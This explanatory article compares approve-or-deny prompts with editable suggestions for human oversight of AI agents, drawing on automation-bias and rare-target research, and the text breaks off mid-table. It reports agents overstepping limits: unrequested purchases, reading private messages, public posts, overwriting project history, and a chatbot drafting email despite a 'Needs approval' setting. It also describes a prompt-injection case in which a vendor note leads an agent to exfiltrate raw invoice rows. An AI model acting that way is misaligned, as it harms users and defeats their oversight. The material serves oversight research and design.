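# Editable suggestions and approve-or-deny prompts for human oversight of AI actions

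## What are editable suggestions and approve-or-deny prompts?

In its simplest form, human oversight of AI actions means that a person checks an AI system's action before the system takes it. Two interface designs allow this. An approve-or-deny prompt is a dialog that shows one proposed action and accepts only yes or no. An editable suggestion is a proposed action or text that the person can change before it takes effect. Many products combine the two, and designers disagree about which one helps people catch errors and understand what software does for them.

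The question matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software, such as running commands or sending messages. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines them as systems that combine large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as searching a calendar, deleting a file or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text containing the tool's name and its arguments (the values to run it with). The surrounding program then reads this text and runs the function, which the model cannot do by itself.

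Oversight happens between those two steps. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a developer kit for building agents. The kit gives the program the tool's name and input, then pauses execution until the program returns an answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its cloud platform, includes an approval gate that can wait for months. Both designs depend on staging, which means keeping a proposed action visible but unexecuted until a person releases it.

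### One email, two designs

Suppose a consultant tells an agent to email the quarterly report to a client. The agent searches her address book and produces a call to an email tool with four arguments: recipients, subject, body and attachment. Two of the three recipients work for the client. The third has the same surname as the client's finance director but works for a competitor.

An approve-or-deny prompt shows the consultant the name of the tool, two buttons and as much of the call as the designer chose to display. Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, with all the arguments, but a dialog can work without them, and she then can't see that a recipient is wrong. Even if the full list is shown and she spots the competitor's address, she can only approve the call, which sends the competitor the report, or deny it, which keeps the report from everyone, including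 the client, and leaves the agent to try again with whatever it can infer from a refusal. Cloudflare's sample audit table records the decision as "approved" or "rejected", along with who decided, when, and an optional reason. If she leaves the reason blank, later readers can't tell from the table that an address was the problem.

With an editable draft, she sees the same message laid out as an email. She deletes the third address and presses Send, so only two people receive the report. The record can then include both the proposal with three addresses and the sent message with two, showing the error and how she corrected it. A program that stages the tool call can store both versions, but an ordinary mail program may keep only the last one. If she overlooks the competitor's address and presses Send, the record looks the same as if she had hurriedly approved the message at an approve-or-deny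 prompt.

Overseeing that email can have at least three aims: stopping harm, so that the competitor does not get the report; repairing the error, so that the client gets it and nobody else does; and understanding, so that the consultant knows afterwards who received which document and could explain it to her boss. A person can achieve one of these without the others. Refusing to send the email stops the harm but does not repair the error. Someone who deletes the competitor's address may never open the attachment, which could be last year's report. Someone else may understand every line of a yes-or-no dialog but have no way to correct a typo. The catch rate is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer stops or correctly repairs, so it combines the first two aims. Researchers have to measure understanding separately, for instance by questioning people after the work is done.

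### Older than language models

In a 1978 report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a computer acting without human involvement. In the wording that later became standard, the computer at level four suggests one course of action and leaves it to the person, at level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. An approve-or-deny prompt matches level five almost exactly. An editable suggestion fits less well, because the scale ranks how much the computer decides and has no level for a person who edits the computer's proposal before approving it.

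A second set of terms comes from aviation. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who wrote guidelines for cockpit automation in the early 1990s, distinguished "management by consent", where the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, from "management by exception", where it acts unless the pilot steps in. Editable suggestions and approve-or-deny prompts are both forms of management by consent. The automatic reviewers that some coding agents now use are closer to management by exception.

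### The forms in between

The simplest form is still common in 2026. When an agent asks to use a tool in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the user may see a confirmation with two basic answers, Allow Once and Skip, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. GitHub describes a similar arrangement for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, which runs searches and reads files without asking but needs the user's approval for anything potentially destructive.

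Many products let one approval cover later actions. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a user of the same editor can approve a command's opening words, such as "npm run build", for the whole session or permanently. The approval then covers that command with other arguments, including ones the user has never been shown. If the consultant's email program worked this way and she had once chosen "always allow" for sending mail, it would have sent the message to the competitor without asking her.

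A slightly richer form lets the person answer yes or no and attach a comment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in Manual mode, where it stops before most actions that change files or reach the network. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation, for running a test suite, shows a one-line description, the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?", followed by Yes, two broader kinds of yes, and No. One broader answer saves a rule so that matching commands no longer prompt, and the other hands further review to an automatic checker. Pressing Tab on the plain Yes or No opens a comment field.

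The prompt labels that key "Tab to amend", which is misleading because the comment doesn't change the proposed action. If the user chooses No, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal, and the agent keeps working. If the user chooses Yes, the model receives the comment only after the action has run. In the consultant's case, "Yes, but leave out the third address" would send the report to the competitor before the model received the instruction. The safe way to use such a prompt is to refuse, explain, and then check the new proposal.

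A prompt to approve, edit or reject an action combines the two designs. LangChain, a widely used software kit for building agents, offers one as a ready-made component. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* lists four possible answers to a paused tool call: run it as proposed, run it with changed arguments, refuse it with feedback, or, for tools that only ask the user a question, reply directly. Its example of an edit is changing an email's recipient before sending it. The developer decides which answers each tool allows, and the sample configuration permits all four for writing a file but only approval or rejection for a database command.

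When a reviewer edits a call instead of approving it unchanged, the model's record of the conversation still shows the call it proposed, even though a different one ran. In the mode LangChain recommends for new agents, the software therefore adds a note before the tool's result, with an explanation that a human reviewer replaced the call on purpose, the version that ran, and an instruction not to issue the original again. LangChain still advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because large changes may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. For example, deleting one address from a message is probably safe, but if a reviewer rewrites half the message, the agent may send a second one.

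Anthropic's developer kit has the same capability but leaves the interface to developers. A program built with the kit can return a modified input along with its approval, and Anthropic's guide lists "approve with changes" as a possible response. However, the accompanying sample code shows a y/n prompt and treats anything other than "y" as a refusal, so developers who copy it get an approve-or-deny prompt.

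Visual Studio Code is moving away from this middle form. Its documentation still describes dialogs in which a user expands a tool call, edits the parameters and selects Allow. But Microsoft now limits such editing to some tools that extensions supply and to the "Local harness", an older program for running agents that it will remove in February 2027. In the Copilot sessions meant to replace it, generic and terminal confirmations are read-only, and Microsoft advises anyone who needs different parameters to reject the call and tell the agent what to change.

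In the next form, edit then run, the software puts its proposal where the person would have typed it, as ordinary text instead of in a dialog, and nothing happens until she runs it. In Atuin, a command-line tool, the user presses the question mark key on an empty line and describes what she needs, and the software returns a command. According to Atuin's documentation, Enter runs the command and Tab inserts it on the line, where she can edit it. The technique dates back to at least March 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison built a plugin whose key feature was filling the terminal with text that the user could edit before executing it. An email draft in the Drafts folder is another example. Unlike a dialog with an edit button, this form leaves no agent waiting for an answer when the person does nothing, so she is under less pressure to give one. But Atuin's Enter key still lets her run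 a command as quickly as she could approve it in a dialog.

At the far end, the person does the work and the AI only comments. The consultant would write the email and choose the addresses, and the software would point out that one of them belongs to another company. The software could still miss the wrong address, but it could not have entered it. This form is rare among agents, whose purpose is to do work for people. The nearest current example may be the security skills that the firm Trail of Bits publishes for Claude Code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) includes them in its catalogue of security plugins as an aid that users call up on demand.

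### Which forms dominate

A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems as of April, mostly coding agents, general assistants and the kits for building them. Of these, 15 pause at run time for a person's approval. Most of the 15 ask about single commands or calls. The most common prompt lets the user answer yes or no and have the system remember the answer, as with "always allow". The survey lists only LangChain as offering a choice to approve, edit or reject. That is probably an undercount, since Anthropic's kit also permits this. Both are developer tools, so an ordinary user sees an edit field only if somebody builds one. The survey drew on public documentation, engineering blogs and similar sources, so its figures describe what vendors offer, not how people answer the prompts.

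The same survey sorts the prompts by how much they show. The least informative are dialogs that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, which Wang and colleagues found as the default in the agent Manus and in ChatGPT Actions, a feature that connects ChatGPT to outside services. Prompts that show the raw text of the command are more common, but few people other than programmers can judge that text. Some systems add an explanation of the risk. Others show a "diff", a view of a file with the changes marked, or a summary that expands on request. These fuller views tend to come with file edits and approval of whole plans. The most common prompt, one command on a single line, is among the least informative. It matters a great deal to the consultant whether that line has room for three addresses.

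Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In a task similar to the consultant's errand, they connected chatbots to a test Gmail account and told them to draft and send an email. Four of the five agents (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT in its chat mode) relied at least some of the time on frequent prompts for the user's decision. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the testers found no way to grant it in advance. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, operates a remote browser. It offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without requesting approval. Only three of the 21 proposals leave it to the user to judge each action as it comes up, because researchers mostly try to spare users such prompts.

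Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when its email permission was set to "Needs approval". They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They consider it a failure of transparency, and it was one, given the setting's name. But an unsent draft ordinarily harms nobody, and it lets the user correct the proposal before it is sent. Designers of a permission system have to decide whether making an editable suggestion needs consent or only sending does, and the setting's label should match their decision.

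Both surveys predate a change in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues wrote in April that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. In current versions of Claude Code, "auto mode" is the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. Users can write rules that still force a prompt, switch back to Manual mode, or have the agent draft a plan that they can edit before work starts. Visual Studio Code keeps manual approval as its own default and offers review by a language model as an option, though Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes. In auto mode, an agent would probably never ask the consultant to approve her email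 unless she had written a rule requiring it, and the classifier would have to detect the wrong third address without her help.

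## What does a reviewer have to do to catch an error?

Suppose the consultant does see the email before it goes out, with the competitor's address on her screen. To stop it, she has to turn her attention to the message, read the address line, compare it with what she intended, and judge that the difference is a mistake. Then she has to press Deny or change the text. If she changes it, the new version also has to be right.

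An error gets through if any of these steps fails. If a reviewer completes each of the first five steps 90% of the time, and the lapses are independent, the reviewer catches only about 59% of errors. Most experiments record only the final answer, so researchers have to infer which step failed.

### Attending and reading

An approve-or-deny prompt interrupts the person, who can dismiss it without reading it. A draft often waits until she opens it, and it usually shows the whole text, which takes longer to read. People often use an agent so they can do other work while it runs, but this divides their attention with either design. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and novices become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention.

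The standard demonstration comes from a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and gave directions for responding. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and said that the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave six directives that the instruments contradicted.

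Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen, and 23% followed all six. Psychologists call missing an unannounced event an omission error and following a wrong directive a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias.

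Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%, but their doubts did not lead them to check individual directives reliably. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

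Skitka then tested four remedies on another 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference, and neither did having a second crew member share the monitoring. Telling students that they must verify each directive didn't reliably help either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced only one of them. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A line such as "Please review carefully" above the consultant's Allow button would therefore probably do little.

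Reviewers of an agent's actions also face habituation. People who see the same dialog every day get used to it and are less attentive before they even start reading. The students mostly avoided this because the experiment took little more than an hour and they knew someone was testing them.

### Comparing the proposal with what one wanted

A reviewer can compare a proposal with her own intention only if she has one. The consultant knows who her client is, but someone who asks an agent to free up disk space may have no opinion about which of forty folders should go, and can only judge whether the list looks reasonable. Neither design solves this problem, because a reviewer can answer an approve-or-deny prompt without first deciding what she would choose, and an editable draft already contains a choice.

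Seeing the proposal first also changes what people think they wanted. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. If an obviously irrelevant number can influence people this way, a plausible draft from a usually competent system should have at least as much influence.

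Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested whether 28 pathology experts anchored on AI estimates. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Overall, though, the experts were more accurate with the AI's help.

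A common measure of this pull is the weight of advice. It divides the distance a person moves, from first estimate to final one, by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first figure did. A ten-second countdown increased the AI's influence. Experts didn't switch from right to wrong more often under the countdown, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

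The denominator of the 7% figure includes all the judgments in which the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But some experts would have changed their minds over two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI, so it's unclear how many.

At an approve-or-deny prompt, anchoring can only push the reviewer towards approval, but with an editable suggestion it can also distort the correction. If an agent proposes a $600 refund when $200 is due, a reviewer who senses that the amount is too high may change it to $450 and think she has fixed the error.

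One remedy is to have people decide before they see the proposal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that in studies of medical images, people rely too heavily on a computer's marks especially when the marks are there from the start, and less so when they appear after the reader's first decision. The consultant, for example, would name the recipients before seeing the agent's draft. That takes little time for an email, but for a hundred lines of code the reviewer would have to do the work the agent was meant to do.

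Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task oneself, but can also increase it. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The title of another study of doctors, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), describes the same mix of benefit and harm that Skitka found in the simulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias still occurs with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

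### Judging, especially when errors are rare

A reviewer can notice a difference and still decide that it is fine, partly because they don't know enough to recognise it as an error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly produced by an AI system, against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted errors, and workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

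Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because the bonus was small or the task was hard. Neither an approve-or-deny prompt nor an editable suggestion can give a reviewer knowledge she lacks. The prompt requires one overall verdict, while the editable suggestion leaves her to judge each part, which gives her more chances to catch a real error but also to mistake something correct for an error.

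How often errors occur also affects judgment. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss rare things more often, even when they are no harder to see. Their volunteers searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like the X-ray images that baggage screeners look at. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that other researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage images, road scenes and mammograms. In a more extreme case, players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

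Psychologists disagree about which step fails when people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and measured separately how well people distinguish targets from other objects and how much evidence they require before reporting one. When targets became rare, the ability to distinguish them did not reliably change, but the evidence required rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated this average. On this account, the failure is in judgment, because people see the target but require too much evidence to report it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and placed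 the failure earlier, at attention.

These studies all used visual searches, so their results may not fully apply to checking something like a list of email recipients. But they suggest a problem for anyone who reviews a good agent. If 199 of 200 proposals are sound, the reviewer learns that the answer is nearly always yes and may come to need strong evidence before saying no. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Office work seldom provides such clear feedback, so the effect may be weaker there than in the laboratory.

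Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect. In some tasks where people sort items into categories, they respond to a shortage of one category by widening it to include borderline cases they would previously have let pass. According to Caruso and colleagues, researchers have not reliably reproduced this finding in visual search. If it does apply to reviewing drafts, people might "correct" more sound text as real errors become rarer. That would do more damage with an editable suggestion, where the change takes effect, than at an approve-or-deny prompt, where the worst result is an unnecessary refusal.

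Planting test items and telling people whether they caught them can lower the miss rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that the benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of target the researchers had planted.

### Acting and repairing

Reviewers can reach the correct judgment after they have already answered. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for a tool, such as a hammer, among other objects in 1,400 displays. Half of them had an extra key that let them reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. In the group with the key, corrections lowered the miss rate for rare tools from 27% to 10%, and nearly all corrections fixed a miss. These people had seen the tool but had already answered "no".

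This explanation fits fast, repetitive work best. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas a radiologist may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Pressing Allow for the fortieth time in an afternoon is also fast and repetitive, and at an approve-or-deny prompt a mistaken keypress releases the action immediately. If the software waited a few seconds before sending an email, the consultant could take it back. An editable draft helps here only if releasing it requires a slower or different movement.

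The answers also differ in the time and effort they take. Allowing an action ends the matter, whereas refusing it often means waiting for a new proposal, and editing it means doing the repair oneself. Beck and colleagues measured the effect of that extra work. Half of their workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one. The workers who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. These effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing and 66% without, and the gap disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

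Both groups saw the same screen and the same question, so the experiment measures the effect of having to fix errors, not the difference between approval and editing. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher share than a useful agent would produce. If most proposals were sound, the drop in needless corrections could matter more than the extra missed errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another fix them.

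A reviewer who edits a suggestion can also get the correction wrong, which can't happen with a yes-or-no answer. The consultant might delete the client's address instead of the competitor's, or change the date in the subject line but not in the body.

### Does an editable box force people to engage?

A common argument for editable suggestions is that editing requires thought in a way that approving does not. To change a sentence, a reviewer has to read it, find the part that is wrong and know what belongs there instead. She can answer an approve-or-deny prompt without doing any of these, so according to this argument, a design that invites editing will lead her to do all three.

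The argument is sound for people who edit, but editing is optional. A person can submit the text in an editable box unchanged with one keystroke, as with Atuin's Enter key.

An editable box may even make it easier to accept a suggestion. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who had written with an AI system described its suggestions as template text that they could modify later. This seemed to make them more willing to keep a suggestion, and one participant called the suggestions "more like a default". Some did not feel that they were making a choice. The study concerned opinions in prose, where keeping a sentence one only half agrees with does little harm, so people may be stricter with a payment or a deletion. But accepting a draft with the intention of fixing it later is dangerous when accepting it also sends the email.

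In Skitka's simulator, the aid only gave directives and the students pressed every button themselves, but they still followed nearly two thirds of the wrong directives. This casts doubt on a broader version of the argument, that people check the actions they have to carry out themselves.

The fact that people who edit more also catch more errors is not good evidence that editable suggestions improve review. Someone who changes a draft has usually noticed something first, so careful reading may cause the editing rather than result from it. To find out whether editable suggestions improve review, researchers have to randomly assign people to either editable suggestions or approve-or-deny prompts and count the errors that each group misses.

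A weaker version of the argument still gives some reason to expect reviewers to catch more faults when they can edit, if the faults are visible and easy to repair. Denying a whole email because of one clumsy sentence feels excessive, so a reviewer at an approve-or-deny prompt may let small faults pass that she would fix in a draft. Editing makes it easier to act on a minor doubt. There is much less reason to expect editing to help with a command whose effects she doesn't understand.

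### A model of what gets through

Simple arithmetic shows how these considerations trade off. Let p be the share of proposals that are faulty and c the catch rate of a person who can only answer yes or no. The share of all proposals that go ahead with an error is then

p(1 − c)

For a person who can edit, let d be the share of faulty proposals in which she detects the error, and r the share of those that she repairs correctly. Her catch rate is dr. But she also changes some proposals that were fine. Let q be the share of sound proposals that she edits, and e the share of those edits that introduce an error. The share that goes ahead with an error is

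p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)qe

As an invented example, suppose 5% of 1,000 proposals are faulty, and c = 0.15, d = 0.6, r = 0.9, q = 0.1 and e = 0.05. The large gap between c and d reflects the assumption that editing makes people more attentive. With these values, the yes-or-no reviewer lets 42.5 of the 50 errors through. The editor misses or fails to fix 23 of them and introduces errors into 4.75 sound proposals, for a total of 27.75 faulty proposals.

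| Share of faulty proposals | Errors after yes-or-no review | Errors after editing | New errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 | 27.75 | 4.75 |
| 2% | 17 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 9.55 | 4.95 |
| 0.5% | 4.25 | about 7.3 | about 5 |

The new errors hardly change from row to row, because nearly all proposals are sound in every case and the editor keeps tinkering with a tenth of them. The errors she prevents shrink along with p. The two designs break even where

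p = qe / (qe + dr − c)

which is about 1.3% with these values. If the agent makes fewer errors than that, editing does more harm than good in this model, even though the editor catches 54% of the faulty proposals and the yes-or-no reviewer only 15%.

The model weights all errors equally, including those the editor introduces, which is often unrealistic. A typo the consultant adds to the message matters less than a competitor's address she fails to remove. If a new error counts for a tenth of an old one, the editor's total at an error share of 0.5% falls from about 7.3 to 2.8, and editing is again the better option. But people who edit commands or payments can introduce errors as serious as the ones they remove.

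The model also leaves out whether the task gets done. At an error share of 5%, the yes-or-no reviewer stops 7.5 faulty actions, but those tasks remain undone at least until the agent tries again. The editor correctly completes 27 tasks that would otherwise have gone wrong. A yes-or-no reviewer may also refuse some sound proposals, which delays work without adding to her error count.

The result depends mainly on whether an editor notices more errors than a yes-or-no reviewer. If she treats the edit box like an Allow button, her detection rate d falls to 0.15, the same as the yes-or-no reviewer's catch rate. Even if she never spoils a sound proposal, she then lets through 43.25 of the 50 errors, slightly more than the yes-or-no reviewer does, because a few of her repairs fail. With these values, she has to detect more than about 17% of errors before editing can have any advantage.

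The formulas treat these rates as fixed, but the research on rare targets suggests that people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If rarity halves both c and d, to 0.075 and 0.3, and the editor keeps changing sound proposals at the same rate, the break-even point rises from about 1.3% to 2.5%.

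## How often do people stop a bad action when asked to approve it?

The worked example in the last section used an invented catch rate of 15% for the yes-or-no reviewer, which is close to a measured rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Two smaller experiments from the same year found catch rates between about 40% and 76%. People in all three experiments answered approve-or-deny prompts, so something other than having those two options must explain the difference.

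### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

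Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (14%) refused to approve the command. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

Subtraction shows that the testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands the classifier caught (15%) and 6 of the 116 it missed (5%), so both let 110 through. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

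Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and the sessions that reached 50 prompts may have belonged to people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

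Anthropic makes the classifier and published the result to justify turning it on by default, so the comparison calls for some caution. The commands in the experiment were probably easier to identify as overreach than most real cases. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, compared with 11% in the experiment. In most of the misses, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has revised the classifier since then, which may explain some of the difference.

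### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. But an acceptance rate is not a catch rate. Let p be the share of prompts that propose something bad, c the catch rate, and s the share of sound proposals that people refuse anyway. Then

pc + (1 − p)s = 0.03

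Neither term can be negative, so c can be at most 0.03/p. If one prompt in ten proposed a bad action, people caught at most 30% of the bad actions. If only one in a hundred did, the 97% approval rate would be consistent with any catch rate from 0% to 100%.

The 3% rate at which users refuse prompts of any kind is more useful as a baseline. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused the dangerous command only slightly more often, about 5% of the time, so some of those refusals may have had little to do with the danger.

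Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents them before starting work. This shows that users often say no to the product. It also fits the idea that they pay more attention to a plan presented before the work than to a prompt that interrupts it.

A higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions in them. A plan contains many decisions, and a user can dislike any of them without anything being unsafe. They may want a different software library, or realise from the plan that they described the task badly. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for another draft, which makes it closer to editing than to refusing a command. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful or have harder tasks. A fair comparison would put the same flaw into a plan and a single approval prompt, and count how many people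 noticed it in each.

Other usage figures suggest that many users would rather not see the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run nearly anything. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people had not already switched off.

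Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Since users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if users review those changes much more carefully than the testers did.

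### Seven unrequested actions in one day

Most people who will supervise agents are not programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry and had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages, or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The software described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

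One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions run. For a second group of 44, a model sorted the actions first. It let eight necessary actions run automatically and passed the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach.

The remaining 35 people set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%). After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after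 correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the actions back to them as prompts. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% for people with no rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in the rules group, a person had approved 133 at a prompt. Yan's data can't show why this group approved more. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

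Some people approved actions they had said they never wanted. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about example actions. In the rules group, 56 prompts for overreach matched an example the person had answered "never" to, and people approved 24 of them. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups.

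A "never" rule would have helped most with private information, because every action in that category was overreach. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, but participants didn't know what the assistant was going to propose. Across all categories, "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions.

Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if it was harmless, which affects the catch rates. Thirty of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, probably because they thought it was a good idea. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises from 60% to about 68%. The group was strictest about the public post, which 7 people approved. About a third approved reading bank transactions, and the same number approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

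### The same request on four screens

Some bad actions look harmless in any one-line prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hostile instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from and remember what the user asked for.

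The researchers tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The first screen showed only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the decision. It quoted the original instructions, highlighted the relevant earlier steps, and briefly stated the consequence just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the stated consequence was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The screen did not label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the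 instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
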